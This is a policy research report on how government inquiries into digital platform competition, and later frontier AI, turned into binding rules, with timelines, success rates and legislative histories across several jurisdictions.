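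| July 2026 | Aliel Machado, who leads work on the bill, submits a revised text | 21 |
| 3 December 2026 | Chamber passes the bill | 26 |

The urgent procedure let the bill skip the Chamber's specialist committees, according to Digital Policy Alert, but the bill still took more than eight months to reach a vote. The Chamber postponed the vote again on 24 November, according to *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais* (Altoé, 2026).

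Under the bill, a new department of CADE would investigate whether a group is "systemically relevant", and CADE's tribunal would decide. A separate proceeding would then set the group's obligations, such as opening an app store to rivals or no longer ranking its own products first. This resembles the German system more than the European one, because designation alone wouldn't trigger a list of duties.

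A group could face designation only if it earns more than R$50 billion (about US$8.7 billion) a year worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. The largest American platforms pass this test easily. The second test looks more demanding. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the Chamber's own account, CADE must consider whether the group controls access to a digital ecosystem and has all six of these characteristics:

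- it operates in markets that connect different groups of users;
- it has substantial market power linked to network effects;
- it is vertically integrated or active in neighbouring markets;
- other businesses depend on it;
- it controls a significant amount of data;
- it operates in a market without effective competition.

A company could challenge its designation on six points, some of which, such as market power, usually need a lot of economic evidence. Under Germany's section 19a, the cartel office did not have to prove dominance in a particular market.

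The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's Big Tech bill clears the House, minus some teeth* (2026) says Machado rewrote the text three times to win votes and weakened it each time. Designations would originally have lasted up to 10 years. By July 2026 he had cut this to six years and allowed a review after two, according to MLex's *Brazil’s digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications* (2026).

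Deputies rejected several amendments that would have weakened the bill much more. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* lists one that would have allowed a company's designation only after its final conviction by CADE for breaking competition law, which would have removed the main advantage of an ex ante rule. Another would have given Congress the last word on each designation. The Chamber also rejected an amendment from the left that would have stopped platforms from charging for interoperability. App developers in Japan have found that a right of access is worth less when the platform can charge a high fee for it.

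Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, says the bill expressly forbids interference with content moderation or free expression. Schatz and his colleagues had wanted a similar assurance in AICOA. Machado may have found it easier to provide one because he needed only a simple majority.

American pressure on Brazil was unusually direct. In a letter of 9 July 2025, President Trump threatened a 50% tariff, mainly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro but also over what he called attacks on American companies' digital trade. Less than a week later, his administration opened a trade investigation that covered digital services. The Brazilian government still sent its bill to the Chamber two months after the letter. American technology companies also opposed the bill, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). Pressure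 from Washington or the companies could have made deputies ask for a weaker bill, but there is little direct evidence of how much it influenced the text.

The Brazilian Report projects that no platform will face a binding obligation before 2028, even if the Senate acts quickly. That would make the lag at least 39 months, nine more than Japan's but 20 fewer than the EU's. If the Senate amends the bill, the Chamber will have to vote on it again. Voters filled two thirds of the Senate's seats in October 2026, and the winners take office in February 2027, so even a short delay would leave the decision to a different group of senators.

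## How many inquiries led to binding rules, how long it took, and what changed

By early December 2026, six of the eleven inquiries had led to a binding rule that carried out their central proposal. The median time to a rule among those six was 62.5 months. That figure is too low, because it leaves out the five inquiries that had not yet led to such a rule. Including them raises the estimated median to 85 months and puts the estimated chance of a binding rule within six years at slightly less than half.

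### The eleven outcomes

Figures in brackets are months since the final report. A plus sign means that the inquiry was still waiting after that many months.

| Inquiry | Final report | Enactment | First conduct obligation | First enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman review, UK | March 2019 | May 2024 (62) | June 2026 (87) | None | Strict |
| Special advisers, EU | April 2019 | July 2022 (39) | March 2024 (59) | April 2025 (73) | Loose only |
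| ACCC 2019, Australia | July 2019 | August 2026 (85) | August 2026 (85) | None | Strict |
| Competition Law 4.0, Germany | September 2019 | July 2022 (34) | March 2024 (54) | April 2025 (67) | Strict |
| CMA advertising study, UK | July 2020 | May 2024 (47) | June 2026 (71) | None | Strict |
| House report, US | October 2020 | None | None (74+) | None | Waiting |
| ACCC 2022, Australia | November 2022 | None | None (49+) | None | Waiting |
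| Mobile ecosystem report, Japan | June 2023 | June 2024 (12) | December 2025 (30) | None | Strict |
| Online platforms inquiry, South Africa | July 2023 | Not needed | July 2023 (0) | None | Strict |
| Digital competition committee, India | March 2024 | None | None (33+) | None | Waiting |
| Finance ministry report, Brazil | October 2024 | None | None (26+) | None | Waiting |

Several entries depend on a judgement about which rule to count. The entry for the German commission uses the dates of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which carried out the commission's central proposal. The entry for the EU advisers uses the same dates, but only in the loose count. The entry for the ACCC's 2019 report uses the date of the News Bargaining Incentive rather than that of the 2021 news code, which had bound no platform by March 2025.

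The European Commission's fines on Apple and Meta are the only enforcement decisions in the table. The British and Japanese rules are less than a year old, and South Africa's commission has preferred to settle with the firms that resisted its orders. One law is too few to usefully estimate how long it takes to reach enforcement.

### Strict and loose counts

Six of the eleven inquiries (55%) led to binding rules on the strict count, which requires the central proposal to bind someone. The loose count accepts any recommended rule, which adds the EU advisers' inquiry and brings the total to seven (64%).

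The loose count excludes the House report because the higher merger fees don't regulate how platforms behave, and the ACCC's 2022 report because the law introducing penalties for unfair contract terms passed before the report came out. Both could arguably be included, which would raise the rate to 82%.

The two UK reports form one chain, and the two Australian reports form another. If each pair counts once, the strict rate is five of nine (56%) and the loose rate is six of nine (67%).

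Merging barely changes the rates, but it makes the Australian result look more doubtful. The Australian chain counts as a success because of payments for news. If its central proposal were the competition regime instead, the strict rate would fall to four of nine, or 44%.

### Why the simple median is too low

The six finished cases took 0, 30, 54, 71, 85 and 87 months, with a median of 62.5 months. The median excludes the House report, which has already been pending for longer than four of the six cases took.

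An inquiry counts as finished only when it produces a rule, so the fast ones are counted first. At the end of May 2026, only South Africa, Japan and the German commission had been counted, and the median was 30 months. Three months later, the UK and Australia had bound their first platforms. The median had more than doubled because it now included these slower cases, not because anything had slowed down.

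The Kaplan-Meier estimate corrects for this. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Each time an inquiry produces a rule, the method calculates what fraction of the inquiries waiting just before then are still waiting. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated share that still has no rule. An unfinished inquiry counts among those waiting up to its current age, then drops out of later fractions without counting as a success or a failure.

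| Month | Event | Waiting just before | Fraction that continue to wait | Estimated share without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | South Africa's orders | 11 | 10/11 | 91% |
| 26 | Brazil drops out | 10 | – | 91% |
| 30 | Japan's obligations apply | 9 | 8/9 | 81% |
| 33 | India drops out | 8 | – | 81% |
| 49 | ACCC 2022 drops out | 7 | – | 81% |
| 54 | German commission's proposal binds | 6 | 5/6 | 67% |
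| 71 | CMA study's proposal binds | 5 | 4/5 | 54% |
| 74 | House report drops out | 4 | – | 54% |
| 85 | ACCC 2019's proposal binds | 3 | 2/3 | 36% |
| 87 | Furman review's proposal binds | 2 | 1/2 | 18% |
| 92 | EU advisers drop out | 1 | – | 18% |

In month 30, for example, nine inquiries had not yet led to a rule, and then Japan's did, leaving eight. The share without a rule therefore fell from 91% to eight ninths of that, or 81%. It first fell below half in month 85, so the estimated median is 85 months.

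Subtracting the last column from 100% gives the share expected to have a binding rule. The same method gives these results for the other ways of counting:

| Cases counted | After two years | After four years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished cases only, strict | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| All eleven, strict | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Linked pairs merged, strict | 11% | 24% | 39% |
| All eleven, loose | 9% | 31% | 72% |
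| Linked pairs merged, loose | 11% | 39% | 70% |

Only South Africa imposed binding rules on a platform within two years of its inquiry's report. Among governments that needed a new law, Japan was the fastest, taking two and a half years.

The six-year figure depends heavily on the timing of one decision. The CMA imposed its first requirement on Google four weeks before the sixth anniversary of its advertising study. If it had acted a month later, the strict estimate would be 33% instead of 46%.

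### How much eleven linked cases can support

The usual 95% margin of error around the 46% would run from about 12% to 81% even if the eleven inquiries were independent of one another, which they aren't. The platform rules for the seven inquiries on the loose count come from only five legal instruments: the UK's 2024 Act, the DMA, Australia's news charge, Japan's smartphone act and South Africa's orders. Japan also borrowed from the DMA, and South Africa told Google to copy some of the changes it had made in Europe.

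The method also assumes that an unfinished inquiry is as likely to lead to binding rules as the others were at the same age, which is probably too pessimistic for Brazil and too optimistic for India.

Changing who gets credit for the DMA would move the six-year figure more than any other reclassification. The strict count credits only the German commission, which gives 46%. Crediting the EU advisers as well would raise the figure to 60%, and crediting neither would lower it to 33%. Crediting neither is defensible, because the European Commission took many of the DMA's obligations from its own competition cases.

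The earlier figures depend more on how Australia's 2021 news code is counted. If it counted as binding from the day it took effect, the two-year share would double to 18%, and the median time for the finished cases would fall to 42 months.

Inquiries missing from the sample could matter more than either change, because the sample favours reports that succeeded. Adding four comparable reports from 2019 that governments had shelved would cut the strict success rate to 40% and the six-year estimate to 31%. Nobody has counted how many such reports exist, so 46% is better treated as a high estimate than a central one.

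### How other official inquiries have fared

Published rates for other kinds of inquiry range from about a fifth to two thirds. Much of the difference comes from whether researchers count whole reports or individual recommendations.

| Source | What it covers | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth law reform agencies | Reports by 12 agencies | 68% on average |
| Law Commission, England and Wales | 262 reports since 1965 | 65% in whole or part |
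| Earlier Australian inquiries relevant to child abuse | 288 recommendations from 67 inquiries | 64% in whole or part |
| Australian royal commissions | 444 recommendations from six inquiries | 45% in whole or part |
| ACCC's 2019 platforms report | 23 recommendations | 26% binding |
| UK health care inquiries | More than 1,400 recommendations from 29 inquiries | Under 22% |

The Law Commission is a statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), governments had implemented 171 of its reports by March 2026, rejected 31 and accepted another 25 that still awaited action. The figure of 171 is generous because it includes any report that ministers have carried out in part, or have accepted and begun to implement.

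The Law Commission also has advantages that platform inquiries lack. It chooses its projects partly by whether they suit an independent, non-political body. Its reports usually include a draft bill, and the House of Lords has a special procedure for Law Commission bills that all the main parties support in principle. Twelve bills have gone through this procedure, including one on the ownership of digital assets such as crypto-tokens, which became law in December 2025, about two years after the original report.

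Law Commission recommendations can still take a long time to become law. In 2016 it recommended protection for people who pay into Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes. Ministers put the rules into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which also carried out the Furman proposals. The rules took effect in January 2026, more than nine years after the recommendation, even though this was a modest consumer measure that no global company opposed.

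The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories, cites the average of 68.3% for law reform agencies. The figure comes from the agencies' own annual reports, and each agency has an interest in reporting a high number.

Royal commissions, Australia's most formal public inquiries, do worse. Stark, Punter and Zarrabi used documents to track the recommendations of six federal inquiries, then interviewed people who knew each field to find out what had changed. They concluded that governments had not extensively implemented the recommendations. Study notes on their article, Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, put the implementation rate at 201 of 444, or 37% if only full implementation counts. Such notes are a weak source for exact figures, but these figures fit the article's conclusion.

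The Knowt notes also describe how a government can appear to accept advice without following it. After an inquiry into the building industry, the government answered 142 recommendations by saying its bill reflected them, but Parliament enacted only 43.

The Parenting Research Centre's *Implementation of recommendations arising from previous inquiries* gives a more favourable Australian figure. It rated 48% of 288 recommendations as fully implemented and 16% as partly implemented. A royal commission on child sexual abuse had selected the inquiries for their relevance to its own work, so they may not be typical.

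The lowest rate comes from Britain. In *Public inquiries*, an Institute for Government report, McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) cite a review by the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining baby deaths at a Chester hospital. The review looked at 29 inquiries since 1994 and found that public bodies had adopted just 302 of their recommendations. Ireton (2025), in *Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, explains that the review covered health care. Many of the recommendations would have changed how hospitals work, which is harder to verify than whether Parliament has passed a law.

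British ministers also face little formal pressure to act. Ireton points out that nobody is legally required to respond to a public inquiry's recommendations. A House of Lords committee wanted the government to respond within three months, but ministers said six was more realistic. The online record in the UK Government's *Public Inquiries* collection covers only recommendations made since 2024.

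Competition authorities tend to publish examples rather than rates. In the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025), a collection of summaries by national authorities, Chile's authority reports nine completed studies and says the government has adopted its proposals "in some cases". Hungary's authority describes a study of rapid COVID-19 tests. After the study, more kinds of shop could sell the tests, and prices fell by almost half. The study recommended that the state relax one of its own rules, which is much easier to follow than a recommendation that Parliament bind Google.

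The eleven platform inquiries are best compared with other rates that count whole reports. Their rate of 55% to 64% is slightly below that of the law reform agencies, but some Law Commission reports have had decades to be implemented, while none of the platform inquiries has had eight years. However, the platform inquiries were selected for their prominence, which probably raises their rate. On balance, there is no good reason to think governments ignore platform inquiries more than other official advice.

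### Where the time went

On the strict count, four new laws produced binding rules. The UK row below starts from the Furman review, and the EU row starts from the German commission's report.

| Law | Report to bill | Bill to enactment | Enactment to first obligation | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK digital markets regime | 49.4 | 13.0 | 24.3 | 86.7 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | 15.2 | 19.1 | 19.6 | 53.9 |
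| Australia's news charge | 84.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 85.0 |
| Japan's smartphone act | 11.9 for both stages | – | 18.2 | 30.1 |

The wait for a bill made up 66% of the combined delay in the UK, the EU and Australia, compared with 14% for the legislature and 20% for the stages after enactment. Australia inflates the first figure because its 85-month wait includes the earlier news code and its collapse. Without Australia, the wait for a bill still made up the largest share, at 46%.

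Most of the unfinished cases have also involved a long wait for a bill. Australia's competition regime has gone 49 months without one, and India's proposal has gone 33. The US is the exception, because lawmakers there introduced bills within nine months of the House report.

The time after enactment varied much less. The UK, the EU and Japan each took 18 to 24 months to designate firms, write detailed rules and give companies time to adapt, and in the EU and Japan this was the longest stage. Germany took far longer under section 19a, with the first prohibition coming more than 60 months after the law. A government that legislates quickly can therefore still expect to wait at least a year and a half, unless it copies Australia's news charge, which applies automatically to any company above its thresholds.

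### Which explanations fit

The power to make binding orders explains the largest difference in speed, since the remedies from South Africa's commission became binding on platforms the day it reported. But this is a single case, and authorities with such a power don't always use it. The UK's CMA had a similar power in 2020 and chose not to use it against Google and Facebook.

Other countries have recently adopted such powers. According to the OECD summaries, Italy's authority has been able to impose remedies after a market study since October 2023, even if no firm has broken the law. Denmark's authority gained a similar power in July 2024, but it can only order changes in conduct, not break up companies, and each investigation is limited to two years. Its first case concerns insurance premiums, so more evidence about how these powers work on platforms will take some time. Business at OECD,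 which represents employers, objects that authorities may overreach because they don't have to prove an infringement. South Africa's record gives some support to the opposite worry, that authorities will be too cautious, because its commission softened several remedies to avoid appeals.

A narrow proposal is easier to draft and has fewer opponents, but this helps only if someone in charge of the timetable wants to pass it. Japan's law regulated four kinds of smartphone software and passed in a year. Among royal commissions, according to the Knowt notes, the government fully implemented the horse flu inquiry's 38 recommendations, which were specific and limited in scope, but only 38% of the building inquiry's 212. The US app store bill failed even though it was about as narrow as Japan's act and a committee had backed it 20–2.

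Germany added its platform rules to a competition bill that it had to pass anyway, which saved time before enactment but not afterwards. India has a draft bill, but its ministers have yet to introduce it.

Having an existing regulator explains very little about whether inquiries led to binding rules, or how quickly. Australia, India and Brazil have established competition authorities but still have no digital markets regime. The UK opened its Digital Markets Unit two years before it introduced a bill, yet needed slightly longer after enactment than the EU did.

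A change of government can speed up or delay a proposal, depending on the new government's priorities. McKee and colleagues note that the ministers who set up an inquiry are rarely still in office to act on it, and that the inquiry into London's 2017 Grenfell Tower fire outlasted several prime ministers. Political turmoil delayed the UK's digital markets bill in 2022. In Australia, the change of government that year helped, because the new ministers passed three reforms that their predecessors had only noted. But the same government has supported the competition regime since 2023 and still has not introduced a bill, despite remaining in office.

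The timing makes US trade pressure a plausible reason that some proposals have not become law. The UK, the EU and Japan had all passed their laws before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, while the competition proposals of Australia, India and Brazil had not yet become law. But India's delay began earlier, and the Indian and Brazilian reports were less than a year old when he returned, so neither would normally have produced a law yet. Australia and Brazil also went ahead with bills despite American objections. Trade pressure probably makes a law politically harder to pass without deciding the outcome.

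Most of these explanations depend on the decisions of a few politicians. In the UK, Australia and India, ministers controlled whether a bill was introduced, and in the US the Senate majority leader controlled whether it got a vote. A narrow bill, or a convenient bill to attach the measure to, makes it easier for them to act, and a threatened tariff makes it harder. Order-making power matters more because it allows binding rules to be made without a decision from them.

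### How the proposals changed

Most proposals changed between the report and the rule, in one of five ways:

- **Narrowed:** Australia's news charge covers payment but not the data sharing or notice of ranking changes that the ACCC wanted.
- **Replaced by commitments:** the CMA accepted promises from Apple and Google on app review instead of imposing conduct requirements.
- **Dropped:** the UK left the Furman panel's "balance of harms" merger test out of its Act.
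- **Enlarged:** the ACCC asked the largest platforms to give notice of their acquisitions, and Parliament made notice compulsory for large deals in every industry.
- **Overtaken by the market:** the CMA had to redesign its search engine choice screen because people had begun to search with AI assistants.

Some changes fit more than one category. The European Commission dropped its "new competition tool" as a separate proposal but kept a narrower version in the DMA. The Commission explains in its note to the OECD that most of the tool's likely uses were digital.

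The most common change seems to have been a narrower scope, which affected the news charge, the UK's fair ranking rule and Brazil's bill. The success rates don't show this, because the strict count counts a conduct requirement on one Google service as a success for a review that called for codes for every firm with strategic market status.

Lawmakers expanded the rules less often, and did so in two ways. Australia applied its merger rules to every industry, which spared ministers an argument about singling out American companies. EU legislators added services and duties to the Digital Markets Act.

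Delay makes a proposal more likely to be outdated by changes in the market. More than six years passed between the CMA's first choice screen proposal and the version that included AI assistants.

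## Study-first AI governance so far

California turned an expert report on AI into binding law in six and a half months. That was about two years faster than Japan, the quickest of the governments that needed a new statute for platforms. The European Union took 73 months to make the first part of its AI Act enforceable, and the law's main duties still don't apply. The UK and Australia have so far held reviews and consultations instead of passing a law. The US federal government has set up several expert groups but passed no law on the most capable models. It restricted one of those models in 2026 without an inquiry.

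| Inquiry or policy paper | Published | Binding result | Months from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | June 2019 | First enforceable bans, August 2025 | 73 |
| EU expert group | June 2019 | High-risk duties, due December 2027 | 101 |
| UK white paper | March 2023 | None | 44+ |
| CMA foundation model review | September 2023 | None | 39+ |
| Australian guardrails proposal | September 2024 | None, abandoned December 2025 | 27+ |
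| US House task force | December 2024 | None | 24+ |
| California working group | June 2025 | SB 53, January 2026 | 6.5 |

These AI cases are only loosely comparable to the platform inquiries. The British white paper and the Australian proposal were government policy papers. The CMA and the House task force asked for few new duties on AI developers, so the lack of a rule after their work is weak evidence of how fast a government acts on advice.

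### California's year between veto and law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers would have had to assess their models' risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits, according to the California Assembly (2025). The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them. Newsom agreed in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

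He then asked a group of academics to study the subject. They published a draft in March 2025 and, after public feedback, a final version on 17 June (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies keep their freedom to develop AI but disclose enough for others to check their safety claims.

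Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and his office (2025) said the new law built on the report. Most of the group's main ideas reached it in some form:

| Working group's idea | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Developers report them to a state agency, normally within 15 days |
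| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who work on safety can report catastrophic risks without retaliation |
| Thresholds that change with the technology | A state agency recommends updates every year, but legislators must pass them |
| Outside evaluation | Developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any |

The last idea was cut back the most. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. Without required audits, the state has to rely heavily on what companies choose to publish and on employees who report problems.

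SB 53 still meets the strict definition of a binding rule. It applies automatically to any company above its thresholds, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though that is a very small sum for OpenAI or Google.

The process was fast mainly because legislators already had a bill. SB 53 had been before them since 7 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, he added provisions to SB 53 based on the group's advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September, at the end of its session. If the bill had not passed by then, it would have had to wait until 2026.

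It also helped that the bill required much less than its predecessor. The California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Several of the largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly made their existing practice mandatory. The CMA's app store commitments from Apple and Google had much the same advantage.

The six and a half months the state took to bring the law into force after the working group's final report do not include the inquiry itself, which took almost nine months from the veto. SB 1047 would have begun to bind developers in January 2025, so the decision to study first delayed binding rules by a year and meant giving up the stricter ones.

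It is less clear what California gained in return. SB 1047 already included written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 also singles out large models, which was Newsom's stated objection to the earlier bill. The report's main contribution was probably political, in that it gave Newsom a set of measures he could sign after vetoing SB 1047. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) says the veto came amid industry opposition. The report was still useful, because the stricter bill never became law.

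### The EU's high-risk rules and the arrival of ChatGPT

The European Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 to advise it on AI. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations on 26 June. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the guidelines had softened the "red lines" he had helped to draft. But the policy recommendations called for a ban on large-scale scoring of citizens and for mandatory assessments of AI systems that could seriously affect people's lives.

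| Date | Step | Months since June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | Commission publishes white paper | 8 |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes AI Act | 22 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 41 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree | 53 |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 59 |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 61 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans apply | 67 |
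| 2 August 2025 | Fines for breaking the bans, and duties on general-purpose models | 73 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 85 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties | 101 |

The white paper proposed mandatory requirements for "high-risk" AI, and these became the centre of the Commission's bill. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as sorting job applications or assessing people for credit. Its developer must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

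A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme well because it has no single purpose to classify. The same model can write a poem, screen a job applicant and help with a chemistry experiment. The Commission's 2021 text had no separate rules for such models. National governments began to discuss them later that year, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The Council's version would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to decide the details later.

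The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and added rules covering the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy then pushed for self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final compromise has two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate their safety, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in the second group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

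Legislators therefore wrote these rules largely without help from the original inquiry. They agreed on them about 12 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the duties applied 20 months after the agreement. This was fast compared with the platform laws, mostly because a suitable bill was already going through the institutions.

The AI Act also complicates the case for speed. The EU passed its Digital Markets Act 19 months after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, the Council would have approved the AI Act in late November 2022, days before ChatGPT's release. The EU would have had rules for high-risk AI systems much earlier, but probably only weak rules, or none, for the general-purpose models that soon mattered most. Amending the law might then have taken years.

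The late addition now applies, but the original core, the high-risk duties, doesn't yet. Most of these duties should have started in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, some countries hadn't chosen their enforcement authorities, and industry wanted more time. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The EU has since moved most of the duties to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts to August 2028.

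The expert group's central proposal therefore does not bind anyone yet, so the group has not succeeded on the strict count. It succeeds on the loose count because the ban on social scoring is in force. The bans applied from February 2025, but authorities could not fine anyone for breaking them until August, so the first enforceable rule comes at 73 months rather than 67.

### British reviews without a bill

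In its white paper of 29 March 2023, the UK government decided against a new law. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, without giving them new powers or a duty to do so. By February 2024, ministers accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems would probably need binding rules eventually, but they wanted to understand the risks better first.

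In May 2023, the CMA opened a review of foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. It published a first report that September. The CMA worried that a few companies could control the computing power, data and expertise that rivals need. In an April 2024 update, it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the largest technology companies to AI developers.

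The CMA proposed non-binding principles for the industry, such as fair dealing and a choice of models. It used its merger powers to look at several of the partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and blocked none of them. The June 2026 requirement on generative AI in Google search came from the separate regime for firms with strategic market status. It addresses some of the same concerns as the review, but there is little basis for crediting the review with it.

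Britain has come close to an AI bill several times. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government said in that month's King's Speech that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Ministers then delayed the bill, and by mid-2025 they were considering a broader one that also covered copyright. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so waiting for them to agree could easily push a bill into 2028.

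Lack of evidence no longer explains the delay very well. Since 2023 the UK government has had an institute, now called the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. Few governments can know more about these systems. But the institute has no legal power to stop a release, even if it finds a serious danger.

Britain has already tried something close to seeking international AI rules before writing its own. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, and companies made voluntary safety promises at the next one, in Seoul, but neither meeting produced a binding rule. There is still a reasonable argument for going international first, because the leading developers are mostly American and a British rule could lead them to release products later in the UK or not at all.

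### Australia's abandoned guardrails

After a consultation in 2023 and advice from a temporary expert group, the Australian government got as far as proposing ten mandatory guardrails on 5 September 2024. They would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers and users of these systems would have had to test them, manage their risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The government published a voluntary version on the same day.

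A Senate committee backed a dedicated law for high-risk AI that November. But in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended a pause while officials reviewed existing laws, with new rules added only where those laws left a gap. In December 2025 the government's National AI Plan dropped the mandatory guardrails in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

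The Productivity Commission had a point, since consumer, privacy and discrimination law already cover many harmful uses of AI. Existing law is less useful against a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because the damage may happen before anyone has broken a rule. A safety institute can study that risk but can't require a developer to do anything about it.

This is the clearest case in which further study replaced a rule. The government went from a draft list of duties to none in 15 months, and during that time it received official advice both for and against them. Ed Husic, the minister who had proposed the guardrails, lost his post after the May 2025 election, which probably made it easier for his successors to follow the more cautious advice.

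### Expert groups and voluntary promises in Washington

Congress has also received plenty of advice on AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2021, four senators published a roadmap in May 2024, and a bipartisan House task force reported in December 2024. All three focused more on research funding, skilled workers, defence and technical standards than on legal duties for developers. The House task force made 89 recommendations and favoured gradual rules for individual sectors.

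In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest training runs, but the department never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration then concentrated on winning the AI race with China and removing rules it considered burdensome, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

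The administration has since moved part of the way back. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September, Trump signed an accord with AI leaders that he has called "morally binding". In October, his new AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biology and the control of models. The task force gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

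Under the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for safety controls by the end of January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. That is much faster than any statute could have been, but the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord resembles the CMA's app store commitments, except that the CMA can use an existing statute if Apple or Google breaks its commitments.

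In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, because of a reported vulnerability. It did so without an inquiry or a new law. The Institute for Law & AI takes no firm view on whether this was wise, but it criticises the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving Anthropic no due process. The case illustrates a risk of waiting too long, since a government without suitable powers may still act in an emergency and do so badly.

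### Three bills before Congress

The oldest of the three main frontier AI proposals began as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, collected comments for seven weeks and introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases.

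Much of this resembles California's law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found only a few notable differences between the June draft and California's and New York's laws. One is that a "critical safety incident" in the draft need not involve actual harm. The California working group may therefore have had some influence in Washington too, though Congress never commissioned its report. New York had already passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act, without a comparable inquiry.

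Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None formally |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
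| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and liability for some unintended actions by models | Celeste Maloy |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a developer increases its models' capabilities. It is the least far along of the three in the legislative process. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later, and they were still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

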